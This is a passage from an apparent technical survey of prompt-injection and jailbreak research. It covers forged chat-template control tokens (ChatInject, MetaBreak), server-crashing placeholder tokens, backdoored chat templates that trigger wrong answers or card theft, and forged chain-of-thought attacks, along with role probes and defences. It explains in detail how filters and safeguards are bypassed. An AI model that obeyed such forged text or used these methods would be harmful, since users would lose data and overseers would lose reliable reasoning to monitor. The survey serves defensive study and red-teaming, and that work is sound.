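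The main argument against giving researchers this access is that it can also be used to produce harmful output. FAR.AI's tests showed that prefill attacks work well on open-weight models, and one leaked or shared key could expose a closed model to the same attacks. Providers could reduce this risk by logging requests and keeping their separate output filters on, though the filters would also block some legitimate research on dangerous requests. Vetting researchers costs money and tends to favour established institutions. Researchers who need a provider's permission may also hesitate to publish criticism of that provider.

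The scientific benefit of prefill is also uncertain. In AuditBench, prefill helped only when another model wrote many response openings, and working without the chat template helped more. A provider that restored only prefill would still withhold the tool that performed best.

Vetted access seems worth offering. It would have few users, and the provider could revoke a user's access after misuse, which nobody can do with published weights. An independent body such as AISI could do the vetting, so that a provider could not exclude its critics.

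## Forged control tokens in web pages and tool results: ChatInject and MetaBreak

In template-token injection, someone with no access to an agent writes the characters of control tokens into text the agent will later read. For example, they might put those characters in a product review. When a shopping agent reads the review, its software copies the text into the token string as part of a tool result. If the tokenizer turns the characters into real control tokens, the tool result appears to end partway through the review and a new message from the user appears to begin.

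Suppose the user has asked for a cheap kettle, and one review has a forged ending.

| Part of the review | What the model may take it for |
|---|---|
| two sentences about the kettle | tool result |
| the characters of the marker that closes a segment | the end of the tool result |
| the characters of the marker that opens a user turn | the start of a new message |
| a request to send the user's address to a stranger | the user's latest instruction |

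Tool results rank lowest among the roles, and the forged markers move the attacker's text to a higher rank.

### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured how much the markers add to an attack's success. It used two benchmarks in which an agent does a task for a user and a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. InjecAgent covers direct harm and data theft, and AgentDojo, in this study, covered banking, travel booking and the chat tool Slack. The attacker could write only in the tool result and knew neither the user's request nor the agent's prompts.

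The plain attack put an urgent demand for obedience before the malicious instruction. ChatInject used the same words but wrapped the demand in the target model's system markers and the instruction in its user markers. A longer version forged a seven-turn conversation, written by GPT-4.1, in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the action is necessary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task. The table gives success rates in percent.

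| Model | InjecAgent: plain | Forged markers | Forged conversation | AgentDojo: plain | Forged markers | Forged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 65.9 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 88.3 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 48.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 13.9 |
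| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 24.7 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 5.2 | 32.1 | 39.0 |

GLM-4.5 shows the effect most clearly, since it almost always ignored the plain instruction but followed the wrapped one in more than half of the InjecAgent cases. Grok-2's results on InjecAgent barely changed, perhaps because its template separates roles with little more than plain words. The forged conversation strengthened the attack on most models but weakened it on Kimi-K2. Persuasion alone often worked on Qwen3, where the same conversation without any markers succeeded in 60.9% of AgentDojo cases.

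The attack also disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 50.9% under the plain attack and 28.3% when the attack used forged markers.

An attacker may not know which model an agent runs, so Chang and colleagues tested open models' markers on three closed models whose templates are secret. On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate rose from 6.4% to 40.1% against GPT-4o with gpt-oss markers, and from 8.2% to 37.0% against Grok-3 with Grok-2 markers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, five of the seven templates lowered the success rate on AgentDojo, but all seven raised it on InjecAgent. Wrapping the instruction in several templates at once also succeeded more often than the plain attack against the three open models tested. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant.

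ChatInject concludes that many closed models use templates much like those of open models. That may be true, but Grok-3's highest attack success rate on InjecAgent, 50.9%, came with the markers of Gemma 3, a Google model. A simpler explanation is that some models give extra authority to anything that looks like role markup, even if it doesn't match their own.

The standard defences did poorly. Chang and colleagues tested three prompt-based ones: warning the model about injected instructions, putting delimiters around tool results, and repeating the user's request afterwards. With any of these in place, attacks with forged markers still succeeded more often than the plain attack did against an undefended agent. Two detectors, including the commercial product Lakera Guard, lowered success considerably. But a detector that flags a tool result removes all of it, so the agent often couldn't finish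 the user's task. The detectors also seemed to react mainly to the markers, since they missed more forged conversations without markers.

### Why a new marker outranks the user's request

In ordinary chat, a model has already answered the earlier messages when a new user marker appears, so it makes sense for the model to focus on the text after the marker. *Separator Injection Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how strong this tendency is in four small, older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

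They gave each model two tasks in a single user message and swapped the order in half the trials. Let F be the share of cases in which the model did the first task and L the share in which it did the last. Their measure of position bias is the average of

F − L

over the two orders. It is 1 if the model does only the first task, −1 if it does only the last, and 0 if it favours neither. With a line break between the tasks, the average was 0.25, a mild preference for the first. With a user marker between them, it was −0.91. In one pairing, Llama 3 went from 0.93 to −1.00, so a single marker turned a model that nearly always did the first task into one that nearly always did the second.

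Llama 3's attention also shifted toward the second task. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Before Li and colleagues added the marker, words in the first task had an average attention score of 0.099 and words in the second had 0.068. With the marker, the averages were 0.044 and 0.125.

ChatInject produced a similar shift on larger models. Adding forged markers to the attacker's instruction raised its share of the attention that gpt-oss divided between it and the user's instruction from 49% to 68%. For Qwen3, the share rose from 47% to 54%. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also reports that forged structure draws an agent's attention from the authentic content to the injected prompt. Attention shifts along with behaviour in these results, but that doesn't prove that attention causes the change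 in behaviour.

### MetaBreak: users who forge the model's answer

In MetaBreak the writer is a user of a hosted chat service, who controls the text of a message but not its labels. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, used control tokens to get answers that the model would normally refuse. Their method combines four techniques:

- **Response injection** makes part of the user's message look like the start of the model's own answer. It recreates prefill on a service that doesn't offer it.
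- **Turn masking** deals with the labels that the service adds around every message, which would otherwise break up the forged answer.
- **Input segmentation** splits sensitive words so that a small content filter misses them while the larger model still understands them.
- **Semantic mimicry** replaces control tokens with ordinary tokens if the service removes the real ones.

The test set had 440 requests on 44 topics, and some of the requests were mild, such as drafting a lease. Four open models that Zhu and colleagues ran themselves answered 28.0% of the requests when asked directly and 62.0% under MetaBreak. Two established methods that reword the request reached 56.8% and 61.6%, so MetaBreak was hardly better without filters. With a content filter in front of the model, MetaBreak averaged 50.6% across three filters, while the rewording methods averaged 39.0% and 15.8%.

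Real services were no safer. On Poe, which offers many companies' models, MetaBreak succeeded on 94.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 405B. Zhu and colleagues found that neither Poe nor HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat site, removed control tokens from users' messages.

They also report success against GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, but in those tests they sent invented assistant messages through the API, which any developer may do, instead of forging tokens. The provider's server added the genuine markers, so filtering typed control tokens can't prevent this attack.

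### Why deleting the markers failed

A service can delete every control token from users' messages before the model sees them. This works against MetaBreak's basic attack, whose average success rate fell to 26.4%, about the same as asking directly. With semantic mimicry, the attack regained most of the success it had lost.

The model never works with a token's number directly. It first looks up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and everything after that depends on the embedding. If the control token has embedding u and an ordinary token has embedding v, the distance between them is

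d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

When d is small, the model receives nearly the same input from either token. A filter that looks for reserved numbers finds none, because the attacker used an ordinary token that users are allowed to type. Zhu and colleagues found replacements close enough to give success rates comparable to those of the real control tokens.

The replacement token's embedding has to be very close to the control token's. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model, lowering the similarity score from 83.1% to 77.1% cut the attack's success rate by 33.9 percentage points. The attacker also needs access to the embeddings, which are public only for open-weight models. Developers might be able to prevent the attack by training control tokens to lie farther from ordinary ones, and a service could check which ordinary tokens lie closest to its markers. Blocking those tokens would sometimes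 damage harmless text.

### Keeping reserved numbers out of untrusted text

Preventing untrusted text from producing markers is a stronger defence than deleting them afterwards. Prevention takes four steps.

1. The application sends the server a list of messages with roles, never a finished string.
2. The server converts the content of each message to numbers separately, with recognition of control tokens switched off.
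3. The server inserts the reserved numbers for roles and boundaries itself.
4. It joins the lists of numbers and passes them to the model without turning them back into text.

If R is the set of reserved numbers and E is the restricted encoder, step 2 guarantees that for any text c

E(c) ∩ R = ∅

A web page can then contain any characters, and the model receives them as ordinary text. Nothing has to be deleted, so an agent can still read an article about chat templates.

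Much serving software still joins the messages into one text before encoding it, and common tools differ in what they do by default.

| Software | Default result when untrusted text contains a marker's characters |
|---|---|
| tiktoken (OpenAI) | an error |
| Mistral's tokenizer | ordinary text, because it converts each message separately |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | the real control token |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | the real control token, in user messages and in tool results |

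*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) confirmed the vLLM result for six markers, though later versions of vLLM may differ. The `split_special_tokens` setting makes Hugging Face tokenizers treat a marker's characters as ordinary text. Turning it on isn't enough if the software has already joined the messages, because the tokenizer would also break up the template's own markers.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* points out that the standard fix does nothing for added tokens that the tokenizer's configuration marks as not special. A developer who relies on the fix should test every marker in the template, including those for tools and reasoning.

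There is good evidence that removing the reserved number works better than asking the model to be careful. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested forged turns on 296 items from three simple language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive. On some models, telling the model to treat the user's message as data stopped an ordinary injected instruction but not a forged turn, while removing the reserved number did stop the forged turn.

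Some attacks still get through, because a model may respond to text that merely resembles a marker. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their forged templates, and the attack still beat plain injection on three models. Part of the reason may be that some markers escaped unchanged, which has about a 28% chance of happening to a 12-character marker (0.9¹²). How a marker looks on screen is irrelevant, because the model responds to what it receives from the tokenizer. When Chang and colleagues instead substituted letters from other alphabets that look the same to a person, the attack did no better than plain text on two models and only slightly better on the third.

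Software can also escape lookalikes, changing them so that they read as quoted text. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, removes invisible characters and then puts a label in front of any line that begins with a role name and a colon, to mark it as content. This helps with models that learned to recognise speakers from plain words, but it doesn't guarantee complete protection. A forger can always find another way to write the line, or can imitate the model's style of reasoning without any markers.

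Building the template on the server closes another route of attack, as long as the server also checks any template options it accepts in a request. vLLM used such options before validating them, so a crafted request could make the service unavailable, according to OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

### One message that stops the server

Forged control tokens can also crash the software that runs the model. Ding and Xu demonstrated this on vLLM, Ollama and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025. All three run models for other applications, and one running copy may serve hundreds of users.

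The fault affects models that accept images or video. When a user attaches an image, the software marks its place in the text with a placeholder token. Before the model runs, the server counts the placeholders and looks up the dimensions of each image. If a user types the characters of a placeholder without attaching anything, the server counts one image and looks for dimensions that don't exist. On vLLM, this raised an uncaught error that stopped the process. On TensorRT-LLM, the first such request corrupted the server's internal state and the second crashed the server.

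OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.6.1 onward and before 0.20.0 as affected, and rates the flaw medium severity. Ding and Xu's slides had already called it fixed in 2025, so an operator who relied on them may have kept running a vulnerable version. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft fixed their cloud services. Ollama and three other open-source projects had not responded, and MLX's developers said it was not a vulnerability.

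A server can prevent this crash by checking that the number of placeholders matches the number of attachments. Encoding user text so that it can't produce reserved numbers would prevent the whole class of faults. Ding and Xu estimate that about 0% of open models use Hugging Face's built-in protection, and say that the serving software won't start when it is turned on. Their automated search found no way to read or change other users' conversations.

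### The person who wrote the template

All these defences depend on the chat template being trustworthy, and most people who run a model locally use the one that came with the download. The template's author can use genuine control tokens to write in any role on every request.

The risk is greatest with GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. Model developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into GGUF files for ordinary computers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million such files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A template is a small program, so it can contain a condition. If m is the conversation and T(m) is what the honest template produces, a tampered template T′ produces

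T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

where π is a hidden system instruction from the attacker, placed before the operator's own. The change takes fewer than ten lines and leaves the weights alone. The attacker picks a phrase that users are likely to type anyway, and until someone types it the model receives exactly the same text as with the honest template.

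Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models using a tampered template with a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger, in this case a request for a precise answer. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model normally said a priest, but said a doctor when the trigger was present. Accuracy barely changed when either the trigger or the tampered template was missing. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models, because each one executes the template before passing input to the model.

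Agents were also vulnerable. In all four trials, a browser agent sent the user's card details to the attacker as soon as a payment form appeared, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 69% with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't seem to come from caution.

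Defences against injected text had little effect, because the instruction arrives as part of the system prompt and not in a tool result. On a second benchmark, warning the Mistral model to ignore injected instructions cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded tampered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, while the template contains only ordinary instructions in plain text. The researchers removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running local models, but neither committed to a fix.

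There is no sign yet that criminals use the method. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) first described it publicly in July 2025. Six months later, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk and found nothing malicious (*Trust at Inference Time*). This is reassuring, but he reduced the data to roughly 50 unique templates, while Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April. Three months of growth can hardly explain the difference. If Hodgkinson's grouping merged templates that differed by only a few lines, it could have hidden a backdoor.

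Operators can easily protect themselves by comparing the bundled template with the one the original developer published, or by loading the developer's version instead. Checking templates is harder for a site that hosts millions of files, because many people change templates for good reasons and a simple comparison would flag all of those changes. A scanner could look for suspicious combinations, such as a test of the user's words followed by a new system instruction, but an attacker can disguise these combinations.

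Fogel and his colleague Omer Hofman released such a scanner in November 2026. According to OWASP (2026), the security organisation that hosted their talk, they have also proposed adding templates, each with a signature and a hash, to CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components. The signature would show who wrote a template and whether anyone had changed it since, but users would still have to decide whether to trust the author.

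## Forged reasoning: CoT Forgery and thought injection

An attacker who can't produce a control token can still imitate the text that normally follows one. The model's own reasoning is the most useful text to imitate, because training teaches a model to rely on the conclusions in its reasoning block. If the imitation works, the attacker doesn't need a persuasive argument.

### How far a model trusts its own reasoning

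In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject wrong claims in their own reasoning. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a memory note from the system. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected a wrong arithmetic claim that appeared only in its reasoning, but it explicitly rejected 86.7% of those that also appeared as a memory note. In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective type of copy raised the rejection rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

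This doesn't mean the models believed the planted claims, because they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Part of the increase came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, whatever its label. The effect may be smaller in models trained to reason. One such model, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 76.7% of the wrong claims in its own reasoning, and outside labels gave no significant improvement.

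Attackers were exploiting this trust by 2025. In H-CoT, a method by Kuo and colleagues, the attacker presents a dangerous request as educational, alters the model's own reasoning, and puts the altered version back into the request. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover later work, reports that refusals fell from 98% to below 2% across models that included OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Because H-CoT starts from the model's visible reasoning, showing reasoning to users also gives attackers material for forgeries.

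### CoT Forgery

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. Ye and colleagues developed CoT Forgery in late 2025 for OpenAI's red-teaming contest, which they won. The attack needs one message and no access to the weights. The attacker gives a second model a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning style. The second model then writes a short passage in that style, concluding that some policy allows the request. The attacker sends the request and the passage together as an ordinary user message, without reasoning tags.

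They tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers at most 4% of the time without forged reasoning, and about 60% of the time on average with it. The two gpt-oss models and o4-mini exceeded 80%, while the three GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%).

A second test hid the forgery in a web page. The user asked an agent to summarise the page and warned it about malicious commands. The page contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of runs on most of the models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With a paragraph of forged reasoning added, the agents tried to upload the file in 56–70% of runs.

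The quality of the argument hardly affected whether the forgery worked. Ye and colleagues replaced the invented policies with absurd ones, such as a rule that the request was acceptable because the user owned a lucky coin. The two kinds of forgery succeeded at nearly the same rate, 60% and 63%. A model that had evaluated the argument as a stranger's claim would presumably have rejected the absurd versions.

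Average success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument. Ye and colleagues then removed one feature of the original style at a time. The middle column is their measure of how strongly the model represents the text as its own reasoning.

| What the rewriting removed | Score as own reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 79% | 61% |
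| "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| all of the reasoning style | 20% | 10% |

The paper presents these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it puts that model's success rate above 80%. The first and last success rates match the averages over six models, so they may come from that test. The differences between rows are still large enough to show that sentence structure and a single phrase both affect the success rate.

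Reasoning in gpt-oss starts directly after a control token, so a "The" at the beginning has no space before it and gets a different token ID from a "The" in the middle of a text. Only the version without the space strongly raises the score by itself.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

The score comes from a role probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a token. Real user messages have a user label and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn style instead of role. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues put each of 250 passages of web text, unchanged, under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe could then learn only how the label affects the activations.

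For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe gives each role r a probability P(r | hₜ). The probability for reasoning is called CoTness:

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Userness, Toolness and so on work the same way. Ye and colleagues then took a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes and measured the CoTness of the model's reasoning under three sets of labels.

| Labels in the input | Average CoTness of the reasoning |
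|---|---|
| correct | 85% |
| none | 83% |
| the whole conversation labelled as user text | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's words scored 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe did distinguish the roles. But removing or changing the labels made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal signal for both "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", and that style affects it more. They use the term "role confusion" to mean that text imitating a role gets that role's authority.

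The same happened with other roles and models. When the researchers relabelled user text from 200 real conversations as tool output, it still had a Userness of 76–88% on four open-weight models, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. For the system role, position mattered most. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

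Even before the model had written anything, the scores also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 forgeries, half of them rewritten in plain prose, by CoTness score. Attacks in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 90% of the time.

The test of ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker imitates a user, used 212 variations of the text around a fixed malicious command. Some stated that the command came from the user or from a tool, some used chat markers from other models, and 30 were controls with no role claim. Only 24% of the variations labeled the command as coming from a user, but these made up the entire top 5% for Userness. A plain statement about who is speaking was therefore enough to change how the model represented the command.

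In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest Userness group to 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success in a statistical model that accounted for the claimed role, with each rise of 10 percentage points multiplying the odds of success by about 1.8.

Ye and colleagues go further, saying the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) suggests this is too strong. Its probes could tell whether a passage served as an instruction or as data, even when the test reversed the link between role and formatting that they had seen in training. The probes scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used only formatting scored 0.508. Models may well hold information about what a passage is for without relying on it when they act.

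### Thought injection in a document

Most of Ye and colleagues' experiments used models from 2025. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models and varied whether the forgery had thinking tags around it. They call the attack thought injection.

Their first experiment had 6,000 trials. The system prompt contained records for 150 invented bank customers and a rule against sharing them. The attacker sent one user message with a short fake thought, for example that the user had already passed an identity check, followed by a request for the data. The fake thoughts did not copy any particular model's style. The attack counted as successful if any complete value from the records appeared in the output, including the reasoning.

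| Model | Without tags | With thinking tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Adding tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, had a modest effect on the smaller Qwen model and made no clear difference on the larger one. Most of the increase on GLM came from fake thoughts that imitated the structure of a model's reasoning. Their success rate rose from 1.2% without tags to 17.5% with them.

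Of the 629 trials that leaked data, 20.8% leaked it only in the reasoning. Some models concluded that they were probably under attack but still repeated the protected data in their reasoning. Anyone who can read the reasoning can see these leaks, but users who see only the answer can't, and a filter that checks only answers misses them. Without tags, leaks only in the reasoning made up a larger share of all leaks, at 28.9% on GLM-5.3-Flash and 33.7% on Qwen3.8-27B.

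The second experiment had 1,200 trials with agents, using MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. A user asked the agent to summarise a business document that contained a hidden malicious task. The task was either to open a reverse shell, which lets an outsider run commands on the agent's machine, or to add a backdoor to a software project and upload the changed code.

Illendula and colleagues wrote each task as a user's instructions, presented as a security exercise. They then asked each model to carry out those instructions and recorded its reasoning. This gave them the same request in three voices. The table shows how often the agent completed the whole task, with 50 runs per figure.

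| Task | Voice of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell | MiniMax's reasoning | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse shell | GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| Reverse shell | a user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor | MiniMax's reasoning | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Backdoor | GLM's reasoning | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
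| Backdoor | a user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model was most vulnerable to text in its own voice, although GLM-5.2 never completed the backdoor task when it read its own reasoning. The recorded reasoning also contained the model's plan for the task, so some of the effect may come from the plan rather than the style. The zeros for the user's voice come from a single, fairly plain set of instructions. Chang and colleagues had much more success against other models when they put a user's request inside forged user markers.

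The agents also mentioned the hidden text less often when it was forged reasoning. They left it out of their final response in 22–100% of runs, depending on the model, voice and tags, compared with at most 18% when the text was in a user's voice. GLM-5.2 completed the reverse shell in only 16% of runs with its own tagged reasoning, but it did not mention the hidden text in any of the runs, including those where the attack failed. A user would therefore not have learned that the document was hostile.

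Illendula and colleagues report that tags made warnings rarer. In their figures, the effect is clear only for text in MiniMax's voice, where tags raised the silent share of GLM-5.2's reverse-shell runs from 22% to 92%. For text in GLM's voice, tags made little difference or slightly lowered the silent share.

### Style or tags?

These results seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues found that style matters more than tags, but on MiniMax-M2.5, putting tags around the model's own reasoning increased success about fivefold.

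Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "tag". Ye and colleagues changed the genuine labels that the software puts around a segment to show its source. Illendula and colleagues changed tags that the attacker had typed inside a segment. A typed tag is another cue the attacker controls, like a plain claim that a command comes from the user, which also worked in Ye and colleagues' tests. In both studies, models acted on text even though its genuine label marked it as coming from outside.

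The effect of typed tags also depended on the style of the text. On MiniMax-M2.5, tags added 34 to 40 percentage points when the text was in the model's own voice, 12 to 14 points when it was in GLM's voice, and nothing when it was in the user's voice. Style and tags seem to strengthen each other, at least on this model.

That leaves a large gap in how well forged reasoning works without tags.

| Experiment | Where the forgery was | Target | Success without typed tags | Success with typed tags |
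|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, harmful requests | user message | six OpenAI models | about 60% on average | not tested |
| Ye and colleagues, agents | web page | OpenAI models | 56–70% | not tested |
| Illendula and colleagues, customer data | user message | one GLM and two Qwen models | 4–12% | 11–14% |
| Illendula and colleagues, agents | document | MiniMax-M2.5, own voice | 8–10% | 42–50% |
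| Illendula and colleagues, agents | document | GLM-5.2, own voice | 0–2% | 0–16% |

Placement can't explain the gap, because Ye and colleagues succeeded in both user messages and web pages. The tasks explain some of it, since Ye and colleagues counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, while Illendula and colleagues required the agent to finish a task that could take many steps. The customer-data trials also used short, generic thoughts, which should work less well if style matters.

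Differences between the models probably explain much of the rest. Untagged forgeries worked for 74% of harmful requests to MiniMax-M2, but in at most 10% of agent runs with the later MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but we would expect such a drop if developers had trained newer models to resist text that merely sounds like reasoning.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models differ in the cues they use. The researchers asked models whether a snippet came from a tool result. Some snippets had misleading content but no fake markers, while others were random web text surrounded by fake markers, so only the structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but was fooled by structure, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content.

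They also showed that training can move a model from one weakness to the other. A tiny model that they built for the purpose at first relied on content and ignored fake markers. After training against misleading content, it resisted such content but started to follow fake markers. Qwen3.5-27B, a full-size model, initially fell for both. Training it against misleading content did not protect it from fake markers in Qwen's own format, and training it against fake markers did not protect it from misleading content.

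Training may have made MiniMax-M2.5 rely more on structure, but nobody has tested this. Or the software may have turned the typed thinking tags into real control tokens, as some serving software does. The agent experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. An operator can rule out the second by encoding untrusted text correctly, but this would still leave the 8–10% of runs in which the forgery worked on MiniMax-M2.5 without tags.

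### Models that doubt their own reasoning

The leading closed models now mostly resist CoT Forgery, according to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026, last updated in June). They think these models have learned to detect that the forged text doesn't sound like their own thinking, but the models do not seem to detect that it came from a user or a web page. The paper gives no figures for either point, so this is an informed impression.

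Ye and colleagues regard this remedy as a safety problem too. A model that can't tell where reasoning came from has to treat its real reasoning as suspect along with the forgeries. That takes up some of the model's capacity, and attackers can keep rewording a forgery until the model accepts it. They worry most about monitoring. People read a model's reasoning to find out what it is about to do and why. If the model sometimes sets aside its own reasoning because the wording seems foreign, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its actions.

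The concern about monitoring is sound, but it doesn't apply to every kind of self-doubt. A model can also question its reasoning because a step is wrong or dangerous, whoever wrote it, as Peng and colleagues' models learned to do. Some of this doubt is healthy, since many models in Chen and colleagues' tests rarely pointed out a false claim in their own reasoning. A model that changes course for this reason can also write down why, so a monitor can read the explanation.

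Style gives a model a weaker reason to doubt forged reasoning. Illendula and colleagues' most successful text was a recording of the target's own reasoning, so its style should match the target's. Anyone can make such a recording with an open-weight model. Hiding the reasoning of closed models makes this harder, but Ye and colleagues still got samples by prompting models until some of their reasoning appeared in the visible answer.

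This kind of doubt could also affect people who write in the reasoning block for legitimate reasons. Operators who insert a closing sentence at a token limit need the model to accept it. Researchers already have to account for models recognising edited turns, and training against forgeries may make this more common.

### Comparing the perceived role with the real one

Recent closed models still confuse roles when an attacker combines several cues. Edelman and colleagues put a forged exchange into tool results, with imitation markers and a convincing user request. The tokenizer treated the markers as ordinary text, not as control tokens. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 each carried out the malicious request about as often when it was forged as when the real user made it. The rates were 29.7% and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5, and 47.8% and 49.8% for GPT-5.4.

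The attacker in this test could insert any characters into the tool result. With AgentDojo's default format, which escapes some characters, the attack failed on Opus 5 but worked on GPT-5.4. With another common format, the attack worked on both models. These attacks imitated a user and did not forge hidden reasoning, so they don't contradict the report that closed models resist CoT Forgery.

Edelman and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on the model questioning its own reasoning. The software always has a record of where each segment came from, so if a role probe shows that the model represents part of a tool result as something else, the software can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Their probe, trained on fake conversations made of random tokens, separated clean inputs from successful attacks almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on real injections.

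Asking the model who wrote a passage was less reliable, because an attacker can include an instruction to lie about it. With such an instruction, Gemma 4 31B identified almost none of the injections and Qwen3.5-27B identified only 25%.

Such a probe should also help against forged reasoning in a web page, since it is trained to distinguish tool output from everything else. It would not catch forged reasoning in a user's message. To catch that, the software would have to look for user text that the model represents as reasoning. Ye and colleagues' CoTness scores suggest this is feasible on gpt-oss-20b, but they note that fewer models separate reasoning cleanly from the other roles.

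Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results with an adapted role probe on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The probe ranked a random successful attack above a random harmless input with probability 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4. For failed attacks, the figures were 0.63 and 0.76. Many of the attacks were plain instructions that didn't impersonate anyone, which a role probe wouldn't be expected to detect. The probe also measured resemblance to system text rather than to user text or reasoning. A method that tracks the model's attention to the untrusted text did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

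Both methods need access to the model's activations, so only the provider or someone running open weights can use them. A developer who uses a model through an API can screen incoming documents for text that reads like a model's reasoning, as Illendula and colleagues suggest. Such a filter would also flag agent logs and articles about reasoning models, which coding and research agents often have to read. The developer can also check the agent's actions as well as its answers. An agent that opens a network connection while summarising a document is suspicious, even if its answer doesn't mention the hidden text.

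## Training a model to keep roles apart: instruction hierarchy, StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE

Forged turns and forged reasoning work because a model treats the role label as only one clue to where text came from. Developers have tried to train models to give the label more weight. Some methods use the ordinary role labels, and others put reserved delimiters around untrusted text. The strongest signal so far is a mark on every token.

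### Training on conflicts between roles

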